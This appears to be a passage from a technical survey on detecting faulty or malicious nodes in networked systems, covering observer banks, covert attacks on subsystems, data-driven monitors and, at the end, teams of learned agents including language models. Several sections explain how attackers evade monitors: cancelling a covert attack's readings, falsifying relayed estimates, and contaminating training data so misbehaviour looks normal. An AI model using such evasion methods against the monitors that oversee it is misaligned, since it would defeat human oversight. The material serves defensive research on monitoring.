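A designer can also secure a few nodes well enough that the others can trust them. Yuan and Ishii's mobile agents fill this role from outside the network. Yuan and Ishii also cite Abbas and colleagues (2017) and Mitra and colleagues (2018), who use trusted or specially equipped nodes so that discarding extreme values works in sparser networks.

The position of the protected nodes matters more than their number. Misbehaving nodes can hide the far side of a vertex cut only if they include every node in the cut, so protecting one node in the cut prevents the attack. The ring has two cuts, {1, 3} and {2, 4}, and protecting nodes 1 and 2 puts a protected node in each. Any input hidden from node 1 has to involve node 2, so nodes 3 and 4 cannot hide anything from node 1 or, by symmetry, from node 2. Nodes 1 and 2 can therefore identify misbehaviour by node 3, node 4 or both,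 although the ring's connectivity is still only 2.

If the protection fails, the network may identify a well-behaved node as misbehaving. Suppose an attacker takes over node 2 and uses the fading input that node 1 cannot distinguish from misbehaviour by node 4. Since node 1 has ruled out node 2, it identifies node 4. If the network then removes node 4, everything node 3 sends to node 1 has to pass through node 2, which the attacker controls.

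## Detection with local models in large interconnected systems

Most of the detectors described so far require the observing node to have the weights of the whole network. In a large system, this information may be unavailable, and a bank of filters covering every set of suspect nodes would be too large to run. Designs for large systems therefore limit what each node has to monitor, or what information it needs about distant parts of the network.

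### A bank of observers for each neighbourhood

Shames, Teixeira and colleagues, in *Distributed Fault Detection for Interconnected Second-Order Systems with Applications to Power Networks*, let every node monitor only its neighbours. Each node has two states, a position ξ_i and a velocity ζ_i, which change continuously (a dot marks the rate of change):

ξ̇_i = ζ_i

m_i ζ̇_i = −d_i ζ_i + Σ_j w_ij (ξ_j − ξ_i)

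The sum runs over node i's neighbours. Links of strength w_ij pull node i towards these neighbours like springs, m_i acts as its mass, and d_i acts as friction. In a power grid, the nodes are buses, and ξ_i and ζ_i are the phase angle and frequency of bus i. In a second version of the model, the nodes respond to differences in velocity and have no friction of their own.

Each node runs one unknown-input observer per neighbour, and each observer is insensitive to a fault at its corresponding neighbour. A node with three neighbours therefore needs three observers, however large the network is. Like other generalised schemes, this bank of observers can identify only a single faulty node, though it can still detect that a fault is present when several nodes are faulty.

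Whether the observers exist depends on what the node measures. The table gives the results for the first version of the model when the network is connected and the fault is at a neighbour.

| Equation that the fault disturbs | What the node measures, for itself and its neighbours | Observer exists |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Positions | Yes |
| Position | Velocities | No |
| Velocity | Positions | No |
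| Velocity | Velocities | No |
| Velocity | Both | Yes |

The second and third rows fail for the same reason as an observer that has to ignore a distant node: the fault does not immediately affect the measurements. The fourth row fails because shifting every position by the same amount changes no velocity, so velocities alone cannot determine the positions. Shames and colleagues conclude that a node needs both measurements to detect a velocity fault in this way. That seems too strict, because detection requires only part of the state. An observer that estimated velocities and differences in position would not need to know the common shift.

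They tested the method on a simulated grid of nine buses, in which the power generated or consumed at bus 6 changes unexpectedly after two seconds. Bus 7 measures the phase and frequency of its neighbours, buses 5, 6 and 8, and identifies bus 6 despite measurement noise. (The paper says that the residual for bus 6 became the largest. Under its own decision rule, the residual insensitive to bus 6 should have stayed the smallest.)

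### When distant parts of the network change

These banks are small, but every observer still contains a model of the entire network. Node i cannot test a neighbour using only that neighbour's equation, because the neighbour also responds to nodes that node i does not measure. Teixeira, Shames and colleagues (2014), in *Distributed Fault Detection and Isolation Resilient to Network Model Uncertainties*, therefore studied what happens when the network loses links but the observers stay the same.

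A lost link changes the network's motion in proportion to the difference between the two nodes it used to join. In a healthy consensus network such differences vanish, so the residuals still settle at zero. Teixeira and colleagues prove that the old observers can still detect a faulty node if and only if

- the network stays connected,
- its known inputs still allow the nodes to reach agreement, and
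- the observing node keeps all its neighbours.

But the node can no longer identify which neighbour is faulty. The fault keeps the nodes' states different, so the missing link disturbs every residual, including the one that should stay at zero. The second condition also does not suit a working power grid, where phase angles must differ for power to flow.

Their remedy is a local model that covers the observing node, its neighbours, its neighbours' neighbours and every link that touches a neighbour. The observing node must measure both states of every node in this area. The rest of the network can affect the area only through the outermost nodes, so the observers treat whatever happens there as unknown inputs. The required observers always exist, because the node measures the states that these inputs disturb. Faults and lost links further away do not affect detection.

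If each measured node and each known link costs the same, no smaller or larger area is cheaper for this design. If the costs differ, a larger area can be cheaper.

With so many measurements, the observing node has all the information that each neighbour uses in its update. The observers in effect repeat the neighbour's calculation, much like the two-hop checks of the previous section, and the node could test each neighbour separately even if several were faulty. As with those checks, a neighbour that relays the measurements from two hops away can falsify them.

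Teixeira and colleagues applied the design to a standard test grid with 118 buses. Bus 19 needed a model with 26 states instead of the 236 needed for the whole grid. When bus 15 began to oscillate after 20 seconds, the residual insensitive to bus 15 stayed at zero and all the others grew, so bus 19 correctly identified bus 15. The grid data did not include the inertia and damping of the buses, so the researchers drew these values at random. They left noise and the choice of thresholds to future work.

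The same scheme can identify faulty links. False data on the link between two of node i's neighbours have the same effect as two simultaneous node faults, and node i can build an observer that ignores both. However, it cannot build one that ignores false data travelling in both directions on one of its own links. If only the incoming data are false, it can discard them and rely on its other neighbours. A broken power line is easier to handle because it changes the grid without falsifying any measurement. In a second simulation, bus 15 correctly identified the loss of its line to bus 33.

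Not every node has to be a monitor. A designer can look for the smallest set of monitors such that every node, including each monitor, has a monitor among its neighbours. If an attacker takes over one monitor, there is then still another next to it. Finding the smallest such set is NP-hard, so the designer of a large network may have to accept a small set that is not guaranteed to be the smallest.

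### Clusters with weak links between them

A network may also consist of clusters whose members influence one another strongly and outsiders only weakly. Pasqualetti and colleagues exploit this in a Local Identification algorithm, which needs no measurements from two hops away. They split the weight matrix of a consensus network into

A = A_d + εΔ

A_d describes the network with all links between clusters removed and each node's total weight on nodes outside its cluster added to its self-weight. Δ describes the removed links, scaled so that ε is the largest total weight that any node gives to nodes outside its cluster.

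Each node runs a bank of filters for its own cluster that ignores links to other clusters, so the effects of those links look like misbehaviour. If a well-behaved node with value x gives weight ε to a node in another cluster with value v, its neighbours calculate that it has added ε(v − x) to its update. With ε = 0.01 and values that differ by 10, this term has magnitude 0.1. The residual of a well-behaved node is therefore not zero, but it is small when ε is small, and a threshold can separate it from the residual of a node that misbehaves more strongly.

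Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that such a threshold exists if the size of every misbehaving input stays between εαu_max and u_max, where α is a constant that depends on the network and the filters. The upper limit is necessary because strong misbehaviour in one cluster leaks into the others. They simulated a network of three clusters with one misbehaving node in each, and read the residuals after five steps. For ε up to 0.01, the method correctly identified misbehaving inputs of size 0.1 to 3. At ε = 0.01, these limits correspond to an α of about 3.3.

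The nodes must also decide quickly. For example, suppose two four-node rings start at the same values, and one node in the first ring gives a weight of 0.01 to a node in the second. If a member of the second ring adds 3 at every step, that ring's average rises by 0.75 per step. After about 14 steps, the well-behaved node in the first ring appears to be adding 0.1. Pasqualetti and colleagues warn that the coupling always prevents correct identification eventually, so they use filters that settle in a fixed number of steps, at most the number of nodes in the cluster.

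Local models greatly reduce the number of filters a node needs. Suppose 100 nodes form ten clusters of ten, with one faulty node in each cluster. A node that shares filters needs nine to cover its own cluster, whereas covering every possible set of ten faulty nodes in the whole network would take about 16 trillion. The required connectivity also falls, from 11 for the network to 2 for each cluster.

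The method is not guaranteed to detect slight misbehaviour. In a 30-node consensus network whose weight matrix has columns that also sum to 1, a node that adds 0.09 at every step raises the average by 0.3 every 100 steps, and it can keep doing so. The algorithm also takes the clusters as given, and Pasqualetti and colleagues left open the problem of finding them.

### Nonlinear subsystems with learned interconnections

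All these designs assume linear equations. *Distributed Fault Detection and Isolation of Large-scale Discrete-time Nonlinear Systems* (Ferrari, Parisini and Polycarpou, 2012) divides a large nonlinear system into subsystems and gives each a "Local Fault Diagnoser". The diagnoser has a model of its own subsystem but learns from data how the neighbouring subsystems affect it. The subsystems may overlap, so several diagnosers can observe the same variable. They combine their estimates of it by a form of consensus, which makes faults in the shared variables easier to detect and isolate.

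A learned model is never exact, so the threshold has to allow for its errors. A version with one state shows how this can work. Let the residual follow

r(t+1) = λ r(t) + e(t) + φ(t)

where e(t) is the error in the learned term, φ(t) is the fault and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. If the designer knows that |e(t)| is at most ē(t), the threshold can follow the same equation with the worst possible error:

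τ(t+1) = λ τ(t) + ē(t)

If the size of the residual starts at or below the threshold, it can cross the threshold only if there is a fault. The threshold is lower where the learned model is more accurate. *A Robust Fault Detection and Isolation Scheme*, by the same three researchers, derives a time-varying threshold that guarantees no false alarms for single nonlinear systems.

The guarantee makes the detector less sensitive. With λ = 0.5 and ē = 0.1, the threshold settles at 0.2. A constant fault adds twice its size to the residual, but the learning error may offset some of this, so only a fault larger than 0.2, twice the largest learning error, is certain to raise an alarm.

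To isolate the fault, the single-system scheme runs one estimator for each type of fault, each with its own adaptive threshold. Unlike the unknown-input approach, this uses knowledge about how parts fail, but it is little help against an attacker whose behaviour matches none of these types. Learning during operation also creates a risk that the learned term will absorb a fault that grows slowly enough, as though it were part of the neighbours' normal influence.

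Teixeira and colleagues object that schemes of this kind need known bounds on how strongly the subsystems interact. Their local design does not need these bounds but requires extra measurements. Later work relaxed other assumptions. Boem, Ferrari and colleagues, in *A Distributed Fault Detection Methodology*, extended the method to subsystems that measure only part of their state. The design in *Plug-and-Play Fault Detection and Isolation* lets subsystems join or leave with changes only to their neighbours' diagnosers, so an operator can disconnect a faulty subsystem before the fault spreads.

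### Observers that estimate the state together

Sometimes the nodes have a good model of the whole system but too few measurements. In a distributed unknown-input observer, each node measures a few states, has access to only some of the inputs, and exchanges estimates with its neighbours until it has the full state. Earlier designs required every node to satisfy Chen's rank condition individually for all its unknown inputs. In a large system the condition usually fails, because an input at a distant unit has no immediate effect on local measurements.

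Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Centralized and Distributed Frameworks in Unknown Input Observer Design*, combined Chen's two conditions into one. Let W_i be the smallest set of state directions that node i must give up so that the unknown inputs do not affect its estimate of the rest, and the error in that estimate fades. Node i can estimate the whole state alone exactly when it can measure whatever it gave up, which means

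W_i ∩ ker C_i = {0}

where ker C_i is the set of states that leave node i's measurements at zero. They then built a distributed observer in which some of the nodes may fail the rank condition.

The follow-up, *Distributed Unknown Input Observer Design* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), drops the condition for every node. In discrete time, it requires only that no direction be missing at all the nodes at once:

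(W_1 ∩ ker C_1) ∩ (W_2 ∩ ker C_2) ∩ … ∩ (W_N ∩ ker C_N) = {0}

This condition is necessary and sufficient for their design. The continuous-time version is stricter because the sets W_i themselves must have no direction in common and the designer must know a bound on the unknown inputs.

In the four-node ring, node 1 cannot estimate x_3 without delay if the estimate must be unaffected by node 3's misbehaviour. Node 2 measures x_3 directly, so the joint condition holds and node 1 can obtain x_3 through the exchange. Node 1 then has to rely on what node 2 sends, so the method suits disturbances and faults in the machinery better than misbehaviour by the nodes that run the observer.

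Zhao and colleagues simulated a direct-current microgrid, a small local power network, with five generating units and 15 states. Each unit measures its own voltage and current and has the value of its own load. Units 1 to 3 share one load and units 4 and 5 share another, so each unit lacks the value of one load, and none satisfies the rank condition. Between time steps, the units average their estimates over several rounds of messages. The table shows the remaining error for a state of size 357.

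| Rounds of messages per time step | Estimation error |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2685 |
| 12 | 0.0493 |
| 14 | 0.0091 |
| 16 | 0.0017 |

Two more rounds cut the error more than fivefold. However, a time step in this simulation lasts one millisecond, so 16 rounds per step means 16,000 rounds per second, which would be demanding for a real communication network. The simulation also tests state estimation rather than fault detection. A node can use the state estimates to detect faults by comparing consecutive estimates with the model, which gives the unknown inputs one step late.

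### Covert attacks on one subsystem

Dividing a system into parts exposes each part to an attack that its own monitor cannot detect. Barboni and Parisini (2020), in *Towards Distributed Accommodation of Covert Attacks in Interconnected Systems*, consider an attacker who controls the commands and the measurements of one subsystem i. The attacker adds η(t) to the command and simulates the effect on a copy of the subsystem's model:

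x̃(t+1) = A_i x̃(t) + B_i η(t)

The attacker then subtracts C_i x̃(t) from the measurements. Because the subsystem is linear, this removes exactly the added command's effect, and the local monitor receives normal readings. The attack requires an exact model of the subsystem but no knowledge of the rest of the network. Unlike a zero-dynamics attack, it doesn't depend on the system's invariant zeros.

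What the attacker cannot remove is the physical effect on the neighbours. Barboni and Parisini give every subsystem two observers to exploit this. One is an unknown-input observer that ignores the neighbours' influence, and the subsystem sends its estimate to them. The other uses the estimates it receives from the neighbours to predict the subsystem's own measurements. During the attack, subsystem i unknowingly sends its neighbours the false state x_i − x̃, while its true state x_i acts on them. Once the estimates have settled, the error of neighbour j's second observer follows

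e_j(t+1) = (A_j − L_j C_j) e_j(t) + A_ji x̃(t)

where A_ji is the strength of subsystem i's influence on j.

As an example, let each subsystem have one state, with A_i = 0.8, A_ji = 0.1 and A_j − L_j C_j = 0.5. The attacker adds 1 to the state at every step.

| Step | Hidden change x̃ in subsystem i | Residual at i | Residual at neighbour j |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0 | 0.1 |
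| 3 | 2.44 | 0 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 2.95 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Long run | 5 | 0 | 1 |

An alarm at subsystem j shows only that one of its neighbours is under attack. In Barboni and Parisini's method, a subsystem therefore flags itself as attacked when all its neighbours raise alarms. This rule can flag the wrong subsystem if two of them have the same neighbours. In a ring of four, an attack on subsystem 3 sets off alarms at 2 and 4, which are also subsystem 1's only neighbours, so 1 and 3 both flag themselves.

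The neighbours can also calculate the size of the hidden change. From the residuals at steps 2 and 3, neighbour j calculates (0.23 − 0.5 × 0.1)/0.1 = 1.8, the value of x̃ at step 2. Subsystem i can combine these results from all its neighbours, reconstruct the added command and subtract it. If the attacker adds a constant amount and every part of x̃ affects at least one neighbour, the correction eventually becomes exact.

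Weak links make covert attacks harder to detect. If A_ji were 0.01, the residual at j would settle at 0.1 instead of 1, and noise could easily hide it. Dividing a network into weakly coupled clusters simplifies local identification but makes it harder for one cluster to detect a covert attack on another. Barboni, Rezaee and colleagues extend the detection method to noise and disturbances of limited size in *Detection of covert cyber-attacks in interconnected systems*, and test it on a simulated power network. They still assume that the attacker targets only one subsystem. Benciolini (2020) treats several simultaneous targets in a master's thesis and tests the methods on a simple simulated data centre.

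An attacker who can change the estimate that subsystem i sends out can defeat the method by adding x̃ back to it. This makes the estimate correct again, so the last term in the equation for e_j disappears and no neighbour raises an alarm. The subsystems therefore have to protect their messages to one another as well as their sensors. In *A Distributed Cyber-Attack Detection Scheme*, Gallo, Turan and colleagues (2020) study attackers who tamper with such messages in a direct-current microgrid. Each unit runs a Luenberger observer and a bank of unknown-input observers, which together detect some attacks that either would miss alone but still miss others.

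## Detecting misbehaviour from data when no model is known

An operator who knows none of the network's update rules may still have a record of the network working normally. If the system is linear and the record is varied enough, it can replace the model.

### How a record can replace a model

Because effects in a linear system add up, the system can also produce any weighted sum of the signals in its record. If the record contains enough different pieces, their weighted sums include everything the system can do.

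A Hankel matrix lists these pieces. It cuts a record f(0), …, f(T−1) into all its overlapping windows of L steps and makes each window a column:

```
           f(0)     f(1)   …   f(T−L)
H_L(f) =   f(1)     f(2)   …   f(T−L+1)
            …        …     …    …
           f(L−1)   f(L)   …   f(T−1)
```

The signal is persistently exciting of order L if the rows of this matrix are linearly independent, meaning that no single linear relation among the values holds in every window. Neither a constant input nor 1, −1, 1, −1 is persistently exciting of order 2, because each value is a fixed multiple of the one before. The input 0, 1, 0 is persistently exciting of order 2, because its windows (0, 1) and (1, 0) are linearly independent.

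Willems, Rapisarda, Markovsky and De Moor published the central result in 2005, and it is now known as Willems' fundamental lemma. Suppose that a system has n states, that its inputs can drive the state anywhere, and that the recorded input u_d is persistently exciting of order L + n. Then signals u and y over L steps are possible for this system exactly when some list of weights g satisfies

u = H_L(u_d) g

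y = H_L(y_d) g

One sufficiently rich run can therefore capture the entire system. Disarò and Valcher (2024) explain in *Behaviors, trajectories and data* that this is the key idea behind data-driven methods. With m inputs, the run must last at least (m + 1)(L + n) − 1 steps, because in a shorter run the Hankel matrix of the input has more rows than columns. For n = 2 states, m = 1 input and windows of L = 3 steps, the minimum is nine steps. A detector can then treat a new window as abnormal if no g reproduces it.

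### A monitor that learns from healthy measurements

A consensus network has no outside commands, so only its starting values make the record varied. Krishnan and Pasqualetti (2020), in *Data-Driven Attack Detection for Linear Systems*, designed a monitor for this case. It uses only the measurements and works as follows:

1. Record the sensors for T steps while the system is healthy, and put all windows of N steps into a Hankel matrix Y.
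2. Find perpendicular unit vectors that span the columns of Y, using a singular value decomposition, and make them the columns of a matrix S. Healthy windows lie in the subspace that these vectors span.
3. Replace each window y_k by its coordinates in that subspace, w(k) = Sᵀ y_k.
4. Find the matrix M that best predicts each w(k+1) as M w(k). If the record is healthy, long enough and free of noise, the fit is exact.
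5. From then on, predict each window as S M w(k−1), and raise an alarm if the real window differs.

This can be done by hand for a network of two nodes. Each node keeps 2/3 of its own value and takes 1/3 of the other's. The monitor reads only node 1 and does not have the weights. If node 1 starts at 0 and node 2 at 54, the monitor records 0, 18, 24, 26.

The windows of two steps are (0, 18), (18, 24) and (24, 26). The first two already span all possible pairs, so S can be the identity matrix and each window is its own list of coordinates. M has to turn (0, 18) into (18, 24), and (18, 24) into (24, 26). The only such matrix is

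```
M =    0     1
     −1/3   4/3
```

The first row only shifts the window along. The second is a learned rule:

y(t+2) = (4y(t+1) − y(t))/3

The eigenvalues of M are 1 and 1/3, the same as those of the true weight matrix.

Suppose node 2 adds 3 to its update at step 3. At step 4, node 1 still has the predicted value of 26.67. At step 5, the prediction is 26.89 but the reading is 27.89, so the monitor raises an alarm. At step 6, the prediction and reading agree again, at 28.30. The alarm lasts only one step, although the network settles at 28.5 instead of 27. The monitor also cannot determine which node was responsible, because the record does not show how an input at either node would affect the readings.

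### How much data the monitor needs, and what it still misses

The required record length depends on two numbers. The observability index ν is the number of steps after which further measurements reveal nothing more about the starting state. The excitability index μ is the largest number of linearly independent states in any one healthy run. Krishnan and Pasqualetti prove that ν + μ − 1 measurements are enough to extract everything a run can reveal. Fitting M takes one more measurement, so the monitor can detect misbehaviour from step ν + μ onward. A monitor with a model can do so from step ν. For the two-node network, detection can start at step 4 without a model and at step 2 with one.

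Without a model, the operator doesn't know ν or μ, so cannot choose the ideal window. Krishnan and Pasqualetti suggest setting N to (T + 1)/(p + 1), rounded down, where p is the number of sensors. This gives Y at least as many columns as rows. They tested this choice on a simulated system with 50 states and 10 sensors, where ν is 15 and μ is 50.

| Monitor | Step from which it can detect misbehaviour |
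|---|---|
| With a model | 15 |
| From data, with the ideal window | 65 |
| From data, with the suggested window | 164 |

Both kinds of monitor detected a single pulse injected at step 249. The data-driven monitor's prediction error then fell below 3% of the pulse's size in about 20 steps. This test system suits the method unusually well because it has no noise, and without inputs its motion repeats every 51 steps without fading, so the recorded data stay varied however long the recording runs.

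After training, the data-driven monitor misses misbehaviour only if the misbehaviour has no effect on the measurements. The same is true of a model-based monitor once it has determined the state, so nodes 2, 3 and 4 of the four-node ring can together avoid detection by either monitor. The main disadvantage of learning from data is the longer initial period during which an attack goes undetected.

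### Unknown-input observers built from data

*On the equivalence of model-based and data-driven approaches* (Disarò and Valcher, 2023) builds an unknown-input observer from an offline experiment that records the known inputs u, the measurements y and the whole state x. The unknown inputs d act during the experiment but are not measured.

Put the recorded states, except the last, into the columns of X_p, and the state that follows each one into X_f. Do the same for the measurements, to get Y_p and Y_f, and for the known inputs, to get U_p. Then look for four matrices that satisfy

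X_f = T_1 U_p + T_2 Y_p + T_3 Y_f + T_4 X_p

This formula gives each next state without using d. The observer applies it to its own estimate:

x̂(t+1) = T_1 u(t) + T_2 y(t) + T_3 y(t+1) + T_4 x̂(t)

If the data are rich enough, the true state obeys the same formula, so the error follows e(t+1) = T_4 e(t) and converges to zero if the powers of T_4 do. This is Chen's observer in different notation, where T_2, T_3 and T_4 correspond to L, H and F.

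Disarò and Valcher prove that such matrices exist under exactly the same conditions as Chen's observer. Let D_p contain the unmeasured inputs, and suppose that the rows of U_p, D_p and X_p are all linearly independent. Each test on the data then corresponds to a test on the model, for example:

```
zX_p − X_f       −B  −E  zI − A       U_p
U_p          =    I   0    0      ·   D_p
Y_p               0   0    C          X_p
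```

Multiplying by a matrix with independent rows does not change the rank. The left side, which contains only recorded data, therefore has the same rank as the matrix of model parameters. That matrix reveals any unstable invariant zeros. A similar argument applies to the condition rank(CE) = rank(E).

An earlier method by Turan and Ferrari-Trecate (2022) computes only one candidate observer from the data. If that candidate is unstable, the designer cannot tell whether a stable one exists. Disarò and Valcher describe all the candidates, so the designer can find out whether any is stable and choose how fast the estimation error decays. In *Data-Driven Reduced-Order Unknown-Input Observers* (2024), they show that an observer with n − p states exists under the same conditions, where p is the number of independent measurements. For node 1 in the ring, this observer has one state instead of four.

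The method relies on two demanding assumptions. The first is that someone can measure the whole state during the experiment. Disarò and Valcher consider this unavoidable because infinitely many state-space models fit the same inputs and outputs. In a network, this requires a special test that logs every node's value, so an ordinary node cannot build the observer from its neighbours' values alone. The second is that the unknown inputs varied enough. Nobody can check this because those inputs were not measured, although a long record with random disturbances will probably satisfy it.

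### Diagnosing faults and handling constraints

Fattore and Valcher (2024), in *A data-driven approach to UIO-based fault diagnosis*, use an unknown-input observer to calculate the exact size of an actuator fault one step after it occurs. With m actuators and r disturbances, the matrix (CB CE) must have rank m + r, so the system needs at least m + r measurements. They give an equivalent test that uses only the data, and an algorithm that produces the observer. Unmeasured disturbances could account for part of the motion, so the data do not determine A and B, but they are sufficient for the test and the algorithm.

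The example has five states, one actuator, two disturbances and three measurements, the minimum number. After training on 150 steps, the observer removes any starting error in three steps and then calculates the fault exactly.

Fault-free training data can be used to predict the effect of an actuator fault because the fault acts through the same channel as the actuator's commands, which the data include. A consensus network has no such commands, so to apply the method there, a designer would probably have to disturb each node deliberately while collecting the data.

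Some systems also have to satisfy constraints at every moment. In a power grid, for instance, the power flowing into a junction must equal the power flowing out. Engineers write such a descriptor system as

E x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t)

where E is now a matrix that has no inverse, so some of the equations do not determine the next state. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Observers Design for Descriptor Systems*, prove that the data-driven and model-based conditions coincide here too, both with and without unknown inputs. The same formula for X_f works whether or not the system has constraints, so the designer doesn't have to find out first.

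Zhang and colleagues also report that descriptor systems generally need less data. The input must be persistently exciting of order n_1 + s + 1 instead of n + 1, where n_1 is the number of states that evolve freely and s measures how the constraints are linked. They state that n_1 + s is always smaller than n, but the two are equal in their three-state example, where n_1 = 2 and s = 1, so the required order is 4 either way.

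### Direct and indirect estimation from noisy data

With noisy measurements, the designer also has to estimate how much healthy data normally vary. Gadginmath, Krishnan and Pasqualetti (2022), in *Direct vs Indirect Methods for Behavior-based Attack Detection*, stack all the inputs and outputs from T steps into one vector Z and raise an alarm when

Zᵀ S⁻¹ Z

exceeds a threshold. Here S is the covariance matrix of Z in healthy operation. This is a chi-squared test without an observer, and it requires an estimate of S from N healthy experiments.

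The direct method calculates the covariance S of the N recorded vectors Z. With one input and one output, S has 105 distinct entries for T = 7 and 406 for T = 14, and each experiment provides only one sample. If N is smaller than the length of Z, which is 28 for T = 14, the estimate has no inverse, so the test cannot use it.

The indirect method first fits a model that predicts each short window of L steps from the previous one, then calculates S from that model. The model has fewer parameters, and each experiment provides T − L training examples instead of one (11 for T = 14 and L = 3).

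In simulations of a three-state system, the indirect method was better with few experiments and the direct method was better with many. The direct method needed more experiments to outperform the indirect one when the detection horizon was longer or there was more noise. Both methods detected more attacks with the longer horizon.

With enough data, the direct method is more accurate because it does not depend on a fitted model being right. Gadginmath and colleagues state that both estimates converge to the true covariance, but their error bound for the indirect method does not shrink to zero. A simple example suggests why. Suppose a state with variance 1 keeps 0.9 of its value at each step, apart from random disturbances, and the sensor adds noise with variance 1. A model that predicts each reading from the previous one alone will multiply it by 0.45, however much data is used to fit it.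 That model implies a covariance of 0.405 between readings two steps apart, but the true figure is 0.81. Using a longer window of past readings reduces this error but does not remove it.

### Training data that already contain misbehaviour

These methods all assume training data free of the misbehaviour they are meant to detect. Gadginmath and colleagues require attack-free experiments, while Fattore and Valcher allow disturbances but no faults. If a node was already misbehaving when the data were collected, the monitor may treat that behaviour as normal.

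In the two-node example, suppose node 2 holds its value at 54 from the start. The monitor records 0, 18, 30, 38 and learns

y(t+2) = (5y(t+1) − 2y(t))/3

This rule correctly predicts the next reading, 43.33, so the monitor raises no alarm. If node 2 stops misbehaving and starts following its proper rule at step 4, the prediction for step 6 is 49.26 but the reading is 48.07, so the monitor raises an alarm.

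A longer record can expose irregular misbehaviour, because no small M will fit it exactly. A longer record does not help here, because holding a constant value is a linear rule. But the learned eigenvalues are 1 and 2/3 instead of 1 and 1/3, so an operator who knows roughly how fast the network should settle might notice that something is wrong.

Contaminated data can also make an unknown-input observer permanently insensitive to the wrong node. If node 2 in the four-node ring misbehaves irregularly throughout the offline experiment, the design treats node 2's input as a disturbance and produces an observer that does not respond to it.

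A covariance-based detector becomes less sensitive if only some of the experiments are contaminated. Suppose a healthy measurement has variance 1, and an attack adds variance 9 in a tenth of the experiments. The estimated variance is then 1.9, and a threshold meant to give 1% false alarms rises from 2.58 to 3.55 true standard deviations.

### Noise and unfamiliar conditions

A healthy record may cover only part of what the network can do. In the ring, one healthy run never contains more than three independent states, although the network has four. This is because equal weights make two different patterns of disagreement fade at the same rate, so they stay in fixed proportion. If node 3 starts at 9 and the others at 0, nodes 2 and 4 are equal at every step, and a monitor trained on this run treats their equality as normal. It will raise a false alarm if the next run starts with node 2 at 9.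 Training on several runs with different starting values avoids the problem.

A consensus network also provides little information once its nodes nearly agree. In the healthy two-node run, the readings at steps 4 to 7, rounded to one decimal, are 26.7, 26.9, 27.0 and 27.0. Fitting a rule to them gives

y(t+2) = 1.99y(t+1) − 1.00y(t)

whereas the true coefficients are 1.33 and −0.33. In a new run that begins 0, 18, this rule predicts 35.9 instead of 24. Errors of the same size in the first four readings would have changed the coefficients by less than 0.02. The best time to record a consensus network is therefore just after it starts.

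Noise also obscures the subspace, because a noisy Hankel matrix usually has full rank. The designer then has to decide which singular values represent the system and which only noise. Krishnan and Pasqualetti's guarantees do not cover this case.

Doubling every value in a healthy window of a linear system gives another healthy window, so a subspace test still accepts it, but the covariance test may reject it. For one input, one output and T = 7, healthy windows have an average score of 14, and a threshold of 29.1 gives 1% false alarms. If the operator doubles the size of the inputs, the average score rises to 35, and more than half of all healthy windows raise an alarm.

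### Nonlinear systems and learned residuals

Most real machines are nonlinear, so a rule learned near one operating point may fail at another. Koopman methods extend the linear approach by adding functions of the state as extra variables. Take a system with

x_1(t+1) = 0.9x_1(t)

x_2(t+1) = 0.5x_2(t) + x_1(t)²

If we define x_3 as x_1², then x_3(t+1) = 0.81x_3(t), and the three variables together follow linear rules. A monitor that reads only y = x_2 can learn the exact rule y(t+2) = 1.31y(t+1) − 0.405y(t). Krishnan and Pasqualetti's fitting step, known as dynamic mode decomposition, is also a standard way to approximate such rules from data.

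Few systems become exactly linear with a small number of extra variables, so the residual usually contains some model error. It is also harder to design an observer that ignores one node's misbehaviour while still detecting another's. If a node adds u to the update of x_1, then x_3 changes by 1.8x_1u + u². The direction of the combined change depends on the state, so a single column of E cannot describe it. The designer could treat the changes in x_1 and x_3 as two separate unknown inputs, but the observer would then need another independent measurement.

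A neural network can instead learn to predict the next reading directly, with the prediction error as the residual. Researchers had trained such detectors on industrial control systems by 2018. Krishnan and Pasqualetti noted in 2020 that the detectors' performance varied and still lacked a theoretical explanation.

A designer can at least control false alarms without analysing the network. Suppose the trained network produces 999 residuals on healthy data it was not trained on, and the designer sets the threshold at the tenth largest. If a new healthy residual is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, it has a 10/1,000, or 1%, chance of exceeding the threshold. This result holds for any predictor, however poor, so it does not ensure that the detector will catch misbehaviour. It also fails if operating conditions change after the designer sets the threshold.

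## Which assumptions hold for teams of learned agents

Some networks consist of agents whose behaviour comes from training instead of from equations that an engineer wrote. They may be reinforcement-learning policies, which learn by trial, error and reward, or language models that work on a task together by exchanging text. The argument that such a team can identify its own malicious members has five premises:

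1. Every honest member follows a rule that the observing member knows.
2. Any departure from that rule is misbehaviour.
3. At most k members misbehave, and they fail independently.
4. Messages travel only along a known, fixed network, and each member sends the same message to all its neighbours.
5. The members' effects on one another add up linearly, and the weights are generic.

If all five hold and the connectivity is at least 2k + 1, every honest member can identify the malicious ones. (The theorem itself allows collusion. Designers need independence to justify a small k.)

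### Reinforcement learning with averaged critics

The premises come closest to holding in a form of reinforcement learning that has a consensus network inside it. Each agent receives a private reward, and the team wants to maximise the average reward of its members. No agent sees the others' rewards, so each keeps a critic, a function that estimates how much reward the team can expect from a given situation. A linear critic multiplies a list of features φ, which every agent can calculate from the situation, by a list of parameters v_i. At each step, agent i corrects its parameters in proportion to the error δ_i that its own reward reveals:

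ṽ_i = v_i + α δ_i φ

where α is the step size. It sends ṽ_i to its neighbours, then replaces its parameters with a weighted average of its own list and theirs. A second function of the same kind estimates the team's average reward at each step.

In *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta (2021) studied an attacker that skips the averaging, learns only from its own reward and keeps sending out its parameters. They proved that every other agent's parameters converge to the attacker's, just as the four-node ring converges to 9 when node 3 holds that value. The whole team then learns policies that serve the attacker's objective. They also simulated five agents on a six-by-six grid, each with its own target cell, using neural networks instead of linear functions. After 200 training episodes, all five agents reached their targets without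 an attacker, but when one agent attacked, only that agent reached its target.

*Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Figura, Lin and colleagues, 2021) shows that discarding extreme values, the obvious defence, can fail when it is done for each parameter separately. In its example, three honest agents receive rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in situation s = 0, and each receives 4 less in situation s = 1. The features are (1, s), so the correct parameters for the average reward are (2, −4). An attacker always sends (5, −10). Even with extreme values discarded, the team's estimate of the average reward in situation 0 ends up above 3, higher than any honest agent's reward.

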